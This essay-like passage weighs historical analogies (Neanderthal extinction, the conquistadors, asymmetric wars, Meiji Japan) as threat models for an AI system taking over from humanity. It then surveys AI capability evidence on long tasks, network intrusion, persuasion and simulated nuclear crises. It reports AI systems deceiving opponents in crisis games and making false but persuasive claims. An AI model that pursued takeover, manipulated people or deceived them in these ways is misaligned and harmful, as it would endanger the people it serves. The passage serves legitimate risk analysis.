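*Inbreeding, Allee effects and stochasticity* (Vaesen, Scherjon and colleagues, 2019) tests whether the Neanderthal population was so small that it might have died out without any competitors. The paper cites estimates of 5,000 to 70,000 Neanderthals in total, and its simulations leave out modern humans. The simulated Neanderthals have the birth and death rates of recent hunter-gatherers, so that they are not inferior by assumption. In the simulations, inbreeding alone endangered only groups of about 50. Allee effects, the problems that come with having too few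 people around, mattered much more. In a sparse population it is harder to find a partner, or enough people for a hunt.

The model represents this by multiplying the share of women who give birth in a year by N/(N + A), where N is the population size and A is the strength of the effect. Without the effect, a third of women give birth each year, or one birth per woman every three years. In a population of 1,000 with A at 301, the share falls to about a quarter, or one birth every four years. That population died out in all ten simulations, which ran for up to 10,000 years each. Four-year intervals are normal among recent hunter-gatherers, so the assumption is not extreme.

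But Neanderthals had lived in small numbers for hundreds of thousands of years. A population certain to die out within 10,000 years would not have lasted that long, so something probably changed near the end. Vaesen and colleagues suggest that the Neanderthals may have had bad luck, and that modern humans may have hastened their extinction just by settling between Neanderthal groups and cutting them off from each other. The idea that population size was decisive has gained support, and *An emerging consensus in palaeoanthropology* (Vaesen, Dusseldorp and Brandt, 2021) describes demography as the main factor.

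Some researchers have given inbreeding a larger role in the Neanderthals' disappearance. *Skeletal Anomalies in The Neandertal Family of El Sidrón (Spain)* does so based on deformities in a single group. The newest genetic evidence comes from *Genetic diversity of late Neanderthals in northwestern Europe* (Bossoms Mesa, Essel and colleagues, 2026), which reports DNA from 27 late Neanderthals in Belgium and France. Harmful mutations had not built up over time, and the best-preserved genome showed no sign of recent inbreeding, whereas genomes of earlier Neanderthals from Siberia did. This is evidence against genetic decline as the main cause of the disappearance, but not against a shortage of people.

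### Climate and interbreeding

The climate swung between cold and mild while the Neanderthals were disappearing, but they had survived such swings before. *Climate change in Europe between 90 and 50 kyr BP* finds that the territory suitable for them held steady or grew in that period, even as their numbers fell. It suggests that some groups got stuck in poorer areas and lost contact with others. Timmermann (2020), in *Quantifying the potential causes of Neanderthal extinction*, simulated Neanderthals and modern humans under a changing climate. According to Popular Archaeology's *Supercomputer model simulations reveal cause of Neanderthal extinction*, only competition could explain such a rapid extinction. Climate may have weakened the Neanderthals, but it is unlikely to have wiped them out by itself.

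Villa and Roebroeks favour the view that a growing population of modern humans absorbed the Neanderthals through interbreeding until nobody looked like a Neanderthal any more. They compare this with the arrival of farmers in Europe about 7,500 years ago. The hunter-gatherers already there were no less intelligent than the farmers, and in some places the two groups lived side by side for thousands of years, but farming eventually replaced hunting and gathering. About 16 per cent of maternal lineages in central Europe today come from those hunter-gatherers.

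If modern humans had kept joining Neanderthal groups, as *A simple analytical model for Neanderthal disappearance due to genetic dilution* supposes, the last Neanderthals should have carried more and more modern human DNA. Bossoms Mesa and colleagues found no recent modern human ancestry in ten of them. By contrast, all 13 genomes of modern humans who lived in Eurasia more than 40,000 years ago contain Neanderthal DNA, and four of those people had a Neanderthal ancestor within about the previous ten generations. One possible reason is that the children of mixed couples mostly grew up among modern humans. That would still be a kind of absorption, but the Neanderthals in northwestern Europe seem to have disappeared without being absorbed.

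### Was there a war?

There is little evidence of violence between modern humans and Neanderthals. *Climate change in Europe between 90 and 50 kyr BP* says that nobody has substantiated proposals that the two confronted each other directly. Feldman told Stanford University that there was "presumably" a lot of violence, since a hand axe can be a weapon, but this was a guess, not a result of his model.

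The physical evidence of violence against Neanderthals is hard to interpret. At Goyet in Belgium, somebody butchered and apparently ate several Neanderthals, who were unrelated and seem to have come from elsewhere. That looks like violence against outsiders, but the attackers may have been other Neanderthals. A Neanderthal man from Shanidar Cave in Iraq had a rib wound that some researchers attribute to a light thrown spear, and hence to a modern human. The inference from the spear to a modern human is weak if, as Villa and Roebroeks argue, the evidence that modern humans had better weapons is poor.

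We have so few skeletons that a lack of evidence for war can't show that people lived in peace. *Living on the edge* gives a better reason to doubt that fighting decided the outcome. Neanderthals were spread so thinly that violence could have wiped out local groups but not the whole population. In the paper's model, a 10 per cent fall in adult survival everywhere would have quickly driven them extinct, but it is hard to see how scattered bands of hunters could have sustained enough violence across a continent to cause that.

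### What carries over to machines

The arithmetic of competitive exclusion applies to anything that multiplies and uses scarce resources. AI systems run in data centres, which use electricity, land and water that people also need. Machines can also multiply much faster than people. If a stock of machines doubled every year while the human population stayed level, the ratio of machines to humans would rise 52-fold in under six years, a rise that took the modern humans in the example 5,000 years. As with the Neanderthals, one side could end up with most of what both need without a battle.

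Whether more machines would hurt people depends on the term a in the Lotka–Volterra equation, which represents how strongly one population competes with the other. A million extra machines that ran on sunlight in a desert might have almost no effect on people, but a million that outbid farmers for water could harm them. We can't tell which to expect from the growth rates of machines and humans alone.

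Unlike the modern humans who walked into Europe, machines are designed by people, who therefore have a say in how fast the machines multiply. People also keep statistics that would reveal a loss of 18 people in 9,000. But people could notice the trend and still fail to stop it, and those who profit from it may not want to.

For now, machines also depend on human industry, as Butler's machines did. Modern humans could have raised children in a Europe without Neanderthals, but if people disappeared tomorrow, no one would mine copper, repair power lines or make new chips. Machines would depend on people less as they became able to do this work themselves.

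Finally, machines can't interbreed with us. Some Neanderthals had descendants who lived as modern humans, which is why a small part of Neanderthal DNA survives. If machines replaced people, we would have no descendants among them, though AI systems that had learned from human writing would keep some of our knowledge and perhaps some of our habits.

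## Does the more capable people win when two peoples fight?

Nobody wrote down what happened between modern humans and Neanderthals, but there are written accounts of many later wars between peoples with unequal weapons and organisation. AI safety researchers often cite the Spanish and Portuguese conquests of the early sixteenth century. The argument for citing them comes mainly from the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, whose *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (2020) claims that a small force can sometimes conquer large parts of the world quickly, even if its technology and cunning are "not that much better" than its enemies'.

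Kokotajlo was responding to a common argument that an AI takeover is unlikely because a new AI system would probably start out in a laboratory, with little money and no army. On a simple view of conquest, it could win only by becoming stronger than the rest of the world combined, which would take almost godlike intelligence or weapons. He thinks the conquistadors are counterexamples, because they won even though they began with a tiny fraction of their enemies' resources, knew little about the places they invaded and spent much of their time fighting each other. He adds that he isn't a historian and that the cases don't prove anything about AI.

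In these cases, "more capable" can only mean better equipped, better organised or better placed. There is no good evidence that Spaniards were more intelligent than the people they conquered, and a Spanish baby adopted in Mexico would have grown up knowing what Mexicans knew.

### The fall of Tenochtitlan

Kokotajlo writes that Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in April 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. The Aztecs ruled several million people from Tenochtitlan, an island city of more than 200,000. On his way there, in early September, Cortés entered Tlaxcala, a state that had held out against the Aztecs for decades. According to the archaeologist David Carballo in *Native conquistadors* (Oxford University Press, 2021), the Tlaxcaltecs and their Otomi allies fought the Spaniards in two places and then decided to join them. They provided food, a refuge, knowledge of the country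 and tens of thousands of experienced warriors.

Cortés went on to Tenochtitlan, where the emperor, Moctezuma, received him warily. Cortés took Moctezuma hostage and tried to rule the city through him. But the expedition was illegal, and in 1520 the Spanish governor of Cuba sent a force twice as large to arrest Cortés. Cortés left 200 men guarding the emperor, marched back to the coast, beat the newcomers in a surprise attack and took the survivors into his army. By the time he returned, the city was turning against his men. Moctezuma died during the fighting (accounts disagree about who killed him), and the Spaniards fled by night with heavy losses.

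The Spaniards took refuge in Tlaxcala. If the Tlaxcaltecs had decided to kill them, the conquest would probably have ended there. Instead, the two groups spent the following months building a coalition against the Aztecs. Some cities joined it, some stayed loyal to Tenochtitlan, and others tried to stay neutral or changed sides. Smallpox, which the invaders had brought, killed many people on all sides.

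The final assault began in May 1521, and the city fell that August. Kokotajlo gives Cortés about 1,000 Spaniards, 16 cannons, 13 boats and between 80,000 and 200,000 native warriors, and gives the Aztecs between 80,000 and 300,000 warriors and 400 boats. On these figures, the two armies were roughly similar in size, and Spaniards made up between 0.5 and 1.2 per cent of the winning one. A man who landed with 500 soldiers did bring down an empire of millions, but he did it by helping one large group of Mexican states beat another.

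Historians have moved towards the second description. In *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*, Restall denies that a few Spaniards brought down great empires with stunning speed, or that native people took them for gods. Publishers Weekly summarizes his view as being that the conquest was in many respects a civil war between native peoples pursuing their own political aims.

The Spaniards got so much of the credit partly because Europeans wrote most of the familiar histories. Native sources have their own biases too. Carballo describes a Tlaxcaltec history, made for the Spanish king, that shows local people greeting Cortés with turkeys. Its makers wanted privileges from Spain, so they had a reason to leave out the battles. A large Otomi map from the same century, however, shows bearded horsemen beheading people.

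Persuading people is part of competence, and Cortés was good at it. But the Tlaxcaltecs were also using him to destroy an old enemy, and they succeeded. They misjudged what would come afterwards. Carballo explains that an empire in this part of the world usually taxed its subjects and left their politics, religion and economy mostly alone. Spain, however, was starting to impose direct control. The Tlaxcaltecs had made a reasonable bargain, judging by every empire they had known. They kept partial self-government for the rest of the century and fought in later Spanish conquests as far away as Central America, but Spain ended up ruling its allies as well as its enemies.

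### Pizarro and Afonso

Francisco Pizarro had even fewer men, only 168, when he arrived in Inca territory in 1532 during a civil war and a devastating epidemic. The emperor, Atahualpa, who had just defeated his brother, let the Spaniards approach because they said they came in peace. Pizarro ambushed him, took him hostage and gave orders to the empire through him for several months. He later had Atahualpa killed, allied with some of the Inca generals and took the capital, Cuzco.

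The rest of the conquest took much longer. The Spaniards ruled through a puppet emperor, Manco Inca, who escaped and led a rebellion. His forces destroyed four columns of Spanish reinforcements but failed to retake Cuzco. The Spaniards also fought a civil war among themselves. Kokotajlo dates complete Spanish control to 1572, forty years after Pizarro arrived.

Afonso de Albuquerque, a Portuguese commander, wanted instead to control trade in the Indian Ocean by holding its main ports. He usually had about a thousand European soldiers. Some of his enemies had more cannons than he did, although Portuguese ships and guns were probably better. He relied heavily on local allies but, unlike Cortés and Pizarro, had no help from plague or civil war. Kokotajlo says that by 1513 Afonso had completed a plan formed in 1506. That is a little generous, because Afonso's attack on Aden failed in 1513 and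 he didn't secure Hormuz until 1515.

Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso might just have been lucky. Kokotajlo replies that it would be a strange coincidence for three men from one small region to conquer so much within a few decades. He also says he hadn't heard of Afonso until the morning he began writing, when he guessed there would be a third case and went looking for it. That makes cherry-picking less likely but doesn't rule it out, since he was looking for a success. When someone asked about failures at *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, a talk he gave later that year, he guessed that six to twelve expeditions had wandered around the Americas, found little and starved. He said this nearly happened to Cortés and Pizarro too.

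### Weapons, experience and disease

The Spaniards' steel, horses and gunpowder mattered, but less than the traditional explanation of their victory suggests. In his talk, Kokotajlo said that their guns took two minutes to reload, so they mostly fought with swords. Many of them swapped their metal armour for the Aztecs' cloth armour, which was more comfortable and nearly as good. The Aztecs killed plenty of them and came close to wiping them out several times. According to the study guide SuperSummary, Restall accepts that weapons were important but calls the claim that they explain everything "a modern manifestation of the old superiority myth".

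To show that weapons weren't enough, Kokotajlo imagines Cortés giving all his equipment to 500 local warriors, training them to use it and going home. He doubts that they would have conquered Mexico. He is probably right, but the reason may be local rivalries and have little to do with cunning. Five hundred armed Tlaxcaltecs would have fought for Tlaxcala, and other cities might have feared that it would rule them as the Aztecs had. A foreigner with few men could look like a useful ally to everyone who hated Tenochtitlan, because nobody expected him to end up in charge.

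His own guess is that the missing factor was skill in strategy and diplomacy, which the conquerors owed to experience. Spain had already conquered the Canary Islands, and the Portuguese had been seizing ports and building forts around Africa for about a century. Pizarro could copy what Cortés had done. Atahualpa had never dealt with Europeans before, and he would have had trouble guessing that 168 men would attack an emperor in the middle of his army. This advantage came from circumstance, since Inca captains would have known what Portuguese kings were likely to believe if they had spent a hundred years raiding the coast of Portugal.

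Several readers objected that Kokotajlo had underrated disease, the first of Restall's five factors. In response, he added the caveat that small forces can do this "in times of chaos & disruption, at least". He later withdrew it, saying that he had read three very long history books and that his original claims were correct.

He may have been too quick to withdraw it. An epidemic can damage a state out of proportion to the number of deaths, because it kills generals, tax collectors and heirs, and the survivors fight over who replaces them. Smallpox killed Moctezuma's successor within months. Many historians think that an epidemic also killed Atahualpa's father and so led to the civil war that Pizarro exploited. Smallpox killed Cortés's allies as well as his enemies, and Afonso succeeded without any epidemic. But Afonso took ports, whereas Cortés and Pizarro took whole empires, which is roughly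 the difference we should expect if disease was necessary for conquering an empire with a few hundred men.

Kokotajlo's more general idea holds even if the caveat should have stayed. In his talk, he described military takeover as "a diplomatic process in which you convince people to obey you". A conqueror wins one battle, gains allies, and uses them to win the next. An AI system could therefore start small too, and he suggests that the war might be between humans and other humans with AI advisers. But a process that depends on allies can fail if they refuse, and Cortés, who needed allies like the Tlaxcalans, had no guarantee of finding them.

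### How often does the weaker side win?

The economist James Miller gives a longer list of precedents in *Precedents for the Unprecedented*, an essay on the risks of superintelligent AI. He includes the conquistadors, the Portuguese and the Normans, who took England in 1066 after a few thousand soldiers won at Hastings. In some of his other cases, the change of ruler was more gradual. The East India Company came to India to trade, then built up an army, collected taxes and took over the work of government. In 1644, a Chinese general let the Manchus through a pass in the Great Wall to help him defeat a rebel army, and they stayed to rule China.

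Miller's cases show that small or initially welcome groups can take over, but not how often they succeed, because he chose the cases as examples of success. To estimate that, we need a list of cases chosen without regard to who won.

The political scientist Ivan Arreguín-Toft made something close to this. Arreguín-Toft (2001), in *How the Weak Win Wars*, studied wars since 1800 between opponents of very unequal size. He measured each side's power by multiplying its population by the number of people in its armed forces. He then halved the stronger side's total, since big countries usually have other commitments, and kept the wars in which it was still at least five times as large. For the Vietnam War, he used these figures:

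- **United States:** 194 million people and 2.5 million troops
- **North Vietnam:** 19 million people and 256,000 troops

After halving the American total, the ratio is about 50 to 1.

In his later book of the same title, the weaker side won 28.5 per cent of 200 such wars. Its share rose over time:

| Period | Wars | Won by the weaker side |
|---|---|---|
| 1800–49 | 34 | 11.8% |
| 1850–99 | 78 | 20.5% |
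| 1900–49 | 43 | 34.9% |
| 1950–99 | 43 | 51.2% |

These figures somewhat overstate the weaker side's success, because Arreguín-Toft's article counts stalemates and unfinished wars as defeats for the stronger side. Even so, having ten times the power on paper did not guarantee victory, especially after 1950.

He measured size, though. He deliberately left technology out of his definition of power, and it doesn't include skill either. The men who landed with Cortés would be the weak side by this measure. In many of the nineteenth-century wars in the data, a European empire was both larger and much better armed, so we can't tell from the results which advantage mattered more. The dataset is good evidence against the claim that the bigger side always wins, but only indirect evidence about whether the more competent side does.

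Arreguín-Toft explains the weak side's victories by the strategies the two sides choose. An attack is direct if it aims to destroy the enemy's forces, and indirect if it aims to break the enemy's will, usually by harming civilians. A weak defender can fight directly, in open battle, or indirectly, as guerrillas. When both sides fought directly or both fought indirectly, the strong side won 76 per cent of the wars. When their approaches differed, the weak side won 63 per cent, and the wars lasted 4.9 years on average instead of 2.7. He argues that delay favours the weak because the stronger country expects a quick victory and its people lose patience.

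The pattern can't explain most of the upsets. The two sides used different approaches in only about 22 of the 170 wars that he sorted by date and strategy. The weak side won 63 per cent of these, or about 14, and 24 per cent of the others, or about 36. So although a good choice of strategy improved the weak side's chances, most of its victories came in wars where his theory predicts that it should lose.

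### Would an AI tire of a war?

Andrew Mack's *Why Big Nations Lose Small Wars* (1975) had earlier explained such defeats by unequal resolve. Mack looked at wars in which an industrial power fought a distant and much weaker opponent. The Vietnamese, with a foreign army in their country, were fighting a total war. But they could not invade France or the United States, so neither power's survival was at stake. The stronger side therefore had to justify every new tax and every conscript to people who could think of better uses for the money and the men. The weaker side could win by holding out until its opponent gave up.

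French troops clearly won the Battle of Algiers in 1957, but their use of torture helped turn people in France against the war, and Algeria became independent in 1962. The United States never had more than a quarter of one per cent of its population in Vietnam as soldiers, though it could have sent many more if the public had been willing. *Great Powers, Small Wars*, in *Strategic Studies Quarterly*, reports that the historian Larisa Deriglazova studied wars of this kind fought since 1945 and also found that great powers lost when pressures at home weakened their will to continue.

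Arreguín-Toft has two good objections to Mack. First, strong countries often persuade themselves that a distant war is vital. Britain fought two small Boer republics in southern Africa partly because it believed its hold on India depended on the sea route around the Cape. Second, if a large difference in power always produced a large difference in resolve, weak countries should have won about as often in the 1820s as in the 1970s, but they won much more often in the later period. Mack's account is better at explaining why some strong countries gave up than at predicting which ones will.

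An AI system would lack most of the pressures that Mack describes, since it would have no voters and no bereaved parents. Dictatorships are a partial guide to how it might behave, because they can suppress protests and hide casualties. Mack points out that Portugal's dictatorship held on to its African colonies longer than the more powerful European empires did, but that its ruling elite was divided over whether the wars were worth it. Several AI systems with different goals might have similar disputes, but a single system with one goal would not.

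It could still decide that a war wasn't worth fighting. A system whose goal was to predict rainfall would have to divert computers and electricity from forecasting to fighting. If it could get enough of both without fighting, continuing the war would make its forecasts worse. Its decision would depend on what it expected to gain and lose, whereas war-weariness comes from the length of the war itself. If the prize were control of all the world's computers, the system might be willing to fight a very long war.

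Mack's theory also assumes that the weak side cannot threaten the strong side's survival. Humans might well be able to threaten an AI's survival by cutting off its electricity or bombing its data centres. Mack expected the usual limits on force to disappear when both sides were fighting for survival, as in the Second World War. So the better people were at threatening an AI system's survival, the less reason they would have to expect it to lose interest in fighting.

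Guerrilla war looks even less promising. Guerrillas avoid pitched battles, which leaves their farms and families within the enemy's reach. Arreguín-Toft argues that the method therefore depends on the enemy's restraint, as well as on friendly civilians and places to hide. An attacker willing to destroy everything guerrillas depend on can usually beat them. Between 1830 and 1859, fighters in the Caucasus repeatedly ambushed Russian columns from the forests of Chechnya. The Russians eventually cut down most of the forest and brought up heavy guns, and the resistance collapsed.

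An AI system might have no moral objection to doing the same, but it might have a practical one if it needed people to keep the power stations running. People could then resist more effectively with strikes and sabotage than with ambushes. The empires that lost after 1950 also had to worry that allies and other governments would object or intervene, whereas nobody would be left to intervene if an AI system were fighting all of humanity.

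### Buying and copying the advantage

Weaker peoples have sometimes obtained weapons as good as their opponents'. In 1896, Italy tried to conquer Ethiopia from its colony in Eritrea. Ethiopia's emperor, Menelik II, had spent years buying rifles and artillery from European dealers and governments, including Italy's own. At Adwa, he had roughly 100,000 soldiers, most with firearms, against about 17,000 Italian and Eritrean troops. The Italians advanced by night with poor maps, their brigades lost touch with each other, and the Ethiopians defeated them one at a time. Italy recognised Ethiopia's independence later that year.

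Menelik could buy rifles from rival European powers instead of making them. To use them, he needed a state that could raise money, feed a huge army and get regional rulers to bring their troops. But rifles bought in the 1890s didn't protect Ethiopia when Italy invaded again in 1935, this time with aircraft and poison gas, and took the capital within eight months. Arreguín-Toft uses Italy in that year to show that strength is relative, since it was strong compared with Ethiopia but weak compared with Nazi Germany.

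Japan learned to make the weapons as well as buy them. When the United States sent warships in 1853 to demand that Japan open its ports, the Japanese government could not stop them, and it soon signed treaties that favoured foreigners. After the Meiji government took power in 1868, it sent officials to study Western countries, hired foreign instructors, introduced conscription and built railways and arsenals. It bought its best battleships from Britain while Japanese shipbuilders learned to build their own. In 1905, Japan destroyed a Russian fleet at Tsushima.

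Nothing suggests that the Japanese became more intelligent between 1853 and 1905. They had a government that could tax and organise the whole country, foreign powers that competed to sell to them, and about fifty years in which nobody conquered them. If the Americans had come to occupy the country at once, Japan might not have had that time.

The Aboriginal peoples of Australia had much less chance to catch up. Britain founded its first settlement there in 1788, and a smallpox outbreak the next year killed a large share of the Aboriginal people around Sydney. Aboriginal people lived in hundreds of separate communities, with no central government to tax them or buy weapons for them all. Settlers took their land, which left them with little to trade. Some got guns, and many communities fought back for years, but the British could bring in more people and sheep than any one community could drive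 out. Settlers and police killed many thousands of Aboriginal people, though Britain never declared war, and it treated the land as if nobody owned it.

Miller uses Australia as an analogy for superintelligent AI, which could gradually take control of resources and institutions until human interests no longer counted politically. The comparison shows that a newcomer can take a continent without winning a decisive battle. It is weaker as evidence about intelligence, since the British advantages lay in ships, numbers, weapons and immunity to disease. The Māori of New Zealand also faced British settlers, but they had decades to trade flax and potatoes for muskets, and Britain signed a treaty with them in 1840. They later fought British troops from trenches built to withstand artillery. They were in a much stronger position than Aboriginal Australians, but they still lost most of their land.

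Whether people could copy an AI's advantage would depend on what the advantage was. In his talk, Kokotajlo gave the example of a rifle with a camera that fires only when it will hit the target. Human armies could capture such a rifle and make their own. They could also copy a better battle plan after losing to it once or twice, if they survived. Such advantages could win a war, but they would probably not last.

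An ability to keep inventing better weapons would be much harder to copy. Capturing one rifle would be of little use if a better one were already on the way. People can't speed up their own thinking, so they would have to rely on their own AI systems to keep up. This would be riskier than relying on rifles, as Menelik did, because an AI system built in the same way as the enemy's might share the enemy's goals. People might also have much less time than Japan had. European and American weapons improved over decades, which gave Japan time to buy one generation of warships while it learned to build the next.

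## In which abilities that matter in a conflict do machines now beat humans?

Competence covers planning, persuading, inventing and acting. No single test measures all of these, so researchers test one ability at a time. Sometimes they match machines against people and sometimes they look for the hardest task a machine can finish, and the oldest tests are games.

### Chess, Go and a simulated dogfight

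In 1997, the IBM computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ points to 2½. In 2016, AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, by four games to one. In August 2020, a program from a small company, Heron Systems, won all five of its simulated dogfights against an experienced F-16 pilot in the final of the AlphaDogfight trials, which were run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency.

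The conditions suited the program. The simulator gave it the other aircraft's exact position, the two aircraft were identical, and neither had missiles. The program also took head-on shots that the US Air Force forbids in training because the aircraft might collide. By 2023, AI software was flying a real fighter jet in practice dogfights against a piloted F-16, but DARPA didn't publish who won.

Chess is a good test of skill because both players start with the same pieces. Some chess programs can now give up a knight at the start and still beat grandmasters in fast games, but no program could win with only a king. Armies seldom start with equal forces, and a win from an equal start doesn't show how large a disadvantage in numbers or position the better side could overcome.

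The rules of chess are also fixed. A player can't buy extra rooks abroad, as Menelik bought rifles, and the other side's pawns can't be persuaded to defect, as some Mexican cities were. And both players agree on what counts as winning, whereas the United States won most of its battles in Vietnam and still lost the war.

A known score also helps machines learn. AlphaGo improved by playing millions of games against itself and finding out whether it had won each one. An AI system couldn't fight millions of real wars, so it would have to practise in simulations, where it would get good at whatever the designers counted as a win.

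### Long tasks done alone

METR, a non-profit research group in Berkeley, measures the length of tasks that AI systems can complete by themselves. It pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, times them, and gives the same tasks to AI systems. A system's 50 per cent time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which it should succeed half the time. The horizon measures task difficulty. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, AI systems are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

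To find the horizon, METR fits a curve to a system's successes and failures. If t is the time a person needs and h is the system's horizon, the system's chance of success is

p = 1/(1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

where b sets how quickly the chance falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half.

Horizons have grown very quickly. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives about 4 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. But METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. To measure a horizon, METR needs some tasks that the system can do and some that it can't, and Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest ones METR had. When METR added the newer Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

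Demanding more reliability shortens the horizon a great deal. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists the horizons at which systems succeed 80 per cent of the time:

| System | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 5.9 hours | 66 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 12 hours | 70 minutes |

The 50 per cent horizon doubled while the 80 per cent horizon hardly changed, though the uncertainty in both is large. Extending the curve for Opus 4.6 to 95 per cent gives a horizon of only about five minutes. That extrapolation goes well beyond what METR reports, but reliability matters in a conflict, where a failed attempt may warn the other side.

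A system with a 12-hour time horizon fails half of the tasks that take people 12 hours, but it isn't necessarily worse than people at those tasks, because people fail too. METR's task lengths come from people who succeeded. ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026) found that accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47 per cent. It also found that a systematic error in the human times could raise or lower a horizon by a factor of 2.3, but that the horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent. The systems' rate of improvement is therefore better known than their current ability.

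Even if AI time horizons double at a steady rate, progress may not be steady. Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes were about equally hard for the machines. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

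METR's tasks also differ from real ones in ways that matter for conflict. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin lists several differences that METR acknowledges: a computer can score every task automatically, no task involves cooperating or competing with anyone, few require careful use of a scarce resource, and few include penalties for mistakes. War involves opponents and shortages, and mistakes have severe consequences. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that even ordinary office work is too messy for METR's time horizons to apply. He uses data from inside OpenAI and Google, where AI systems could complete only much shorter tasks than the benchmark suggested.

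In November 2026, METR published an update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). The update added longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some abilities were still growing exponentially, but AI systems were weaker at tasks that needed judgement than at coding.

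### Breaking into computers

Machines have improved most visibly this year at computer intrusion. The UK government's AI Security Institute runs simulated attacks on company networks. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first AI system to complete one, on a small and weakly defended network. In December, the institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two OpenAI systems had completed its hardest simulation, in which the designers had not planted a way in.

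Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra solved the simulation in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it. The median cost of a successful run was $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra took just over five hours to solve the simulation, which had taken five months to build, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

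These scores compare AI systems with each other, so we can't tell from them how a team of expert human attackers would have done. The conditions also favoured the AI systems, because OpenAI's usual safeguards were off, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the systems more initial access than the institute intended. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warns against taking the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation or evade a capable security team. But he adds that the simulated network may have been more secure than many real ones. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into a real company, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

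A machine attacker that costs $168 can try thousands of networks and will succeed if only a few of them are badly defended. Equally skilled human attackers would be at a disadvantage because there are so few of them.

### Persuasion

The best evidence that machines beat human experts at something useful in a conflict comes from research on persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy on a 100-point scale, chatted by text with a human or an AI system for about 14 minutes, and rated it again.

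The strongest human opponents were 56 competitive debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the topics, had paid time to research them, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They shifted people's views by 8.3 points compared with a non-political chat, but the AI systems shifted views by 4.6 points more. After 43 of the debaters spent eight hours with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have said in their place, the AI was still 4.1 points ahead.

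The AI's advantage disappeared when the researchers made it write like a human, with about 50 words in each message and a delay of about a minute and a half. Under these limits, it matched the coached debaters and made 12 factual claims in a conversation, compared with about 37 without them. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones. The AI seems to have won by saying more, and an AI system in a real conflict would not have to slow down.

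In the last experiment, professional fundraisers and an AI system asked people to give some of a £1 bonus to charity. The fundraisers raised donations by 6.6 pence per person, and the AI by 21.3 pence.

Most of these effects faded. When the researchers contacted people from the first three experiments again 5 to 10 months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and they could no longer detect the human persuaders' effect. For donations, they could detect neither effect after four and a half months. An AI system might make up for this by talking to the same people every week, though nobody knows whether the effects would add up.

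Winning allies is also different from changing a stranger's mind about a policy. The Tlaxcaltecs joined Cortés after fighting him, had a great deal to lose, and could watch what he did next. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that their persuaders and listeners were strangers, and that an AI system's advantage may not hold against people the listener already knows and trusts. They also didn't test spoken or face-to-face conversation. Still, an AI system could hold millions of text conversations at once, which might matter more in a conflict than being slightly more persuasive in each.

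### Strategy and forecasting

In *AI Arms and Influence*, the political scientist Kenneth Payne (2026) tested how AI systems behave in a crisis between two nuclear-armed states. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the opposing leaders in 21 games. On each turn, both players simultaneously chose actions ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Before acting, each player announced an intention, which it didn't have to follow.

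The systems often tried to deceive each other, and they reasoned at length about what the other side believed. None chose to accommodate its opponent or withdraw, although they sometimes reduced the level of violence. Threats more often led the other side to escalate than to comply.

How well a system did depended heavily on whether the game had a deadline. Claude Sonnet 4 won all its open-ended games against the other systems but only a third of those with a deadline, while GPT-5.2 won none of its open-ended games and three-quarters of those with a deadline. Each played only 12 games against its rivals, so these win rates are rough. But the ranking is a poor guide to who would win a war, because it reversed when the games had a deadline.

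Payne's games are evidence that AI systems can plan and bluff, but they had no human players, so we can't tell whether a human leader would do better. Payne cites an earlier comparison by Lamparth and colleagues, in which language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. This difference in temperament doesn't show that the models were more capable, since aggression can lose a war as well as win one.

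Forecasting is easier to score. The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench asks people and AI systems for probabilities of future events and grades them by Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). Lower is better, and always answering 50 per cent scores 0.25. In October 2025, superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in earlier tournaments, scored 0.081 and the best language model scored 0.101. The institute's trend line projected that machines would catch up around the end of 2026, so the gap may have closed by now.

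A general has to forecast what an enemy will do while the enemy tries to make that forecast wrong, and few questions in a forecasting tournament involve such an opponent.

### Biology and physical action

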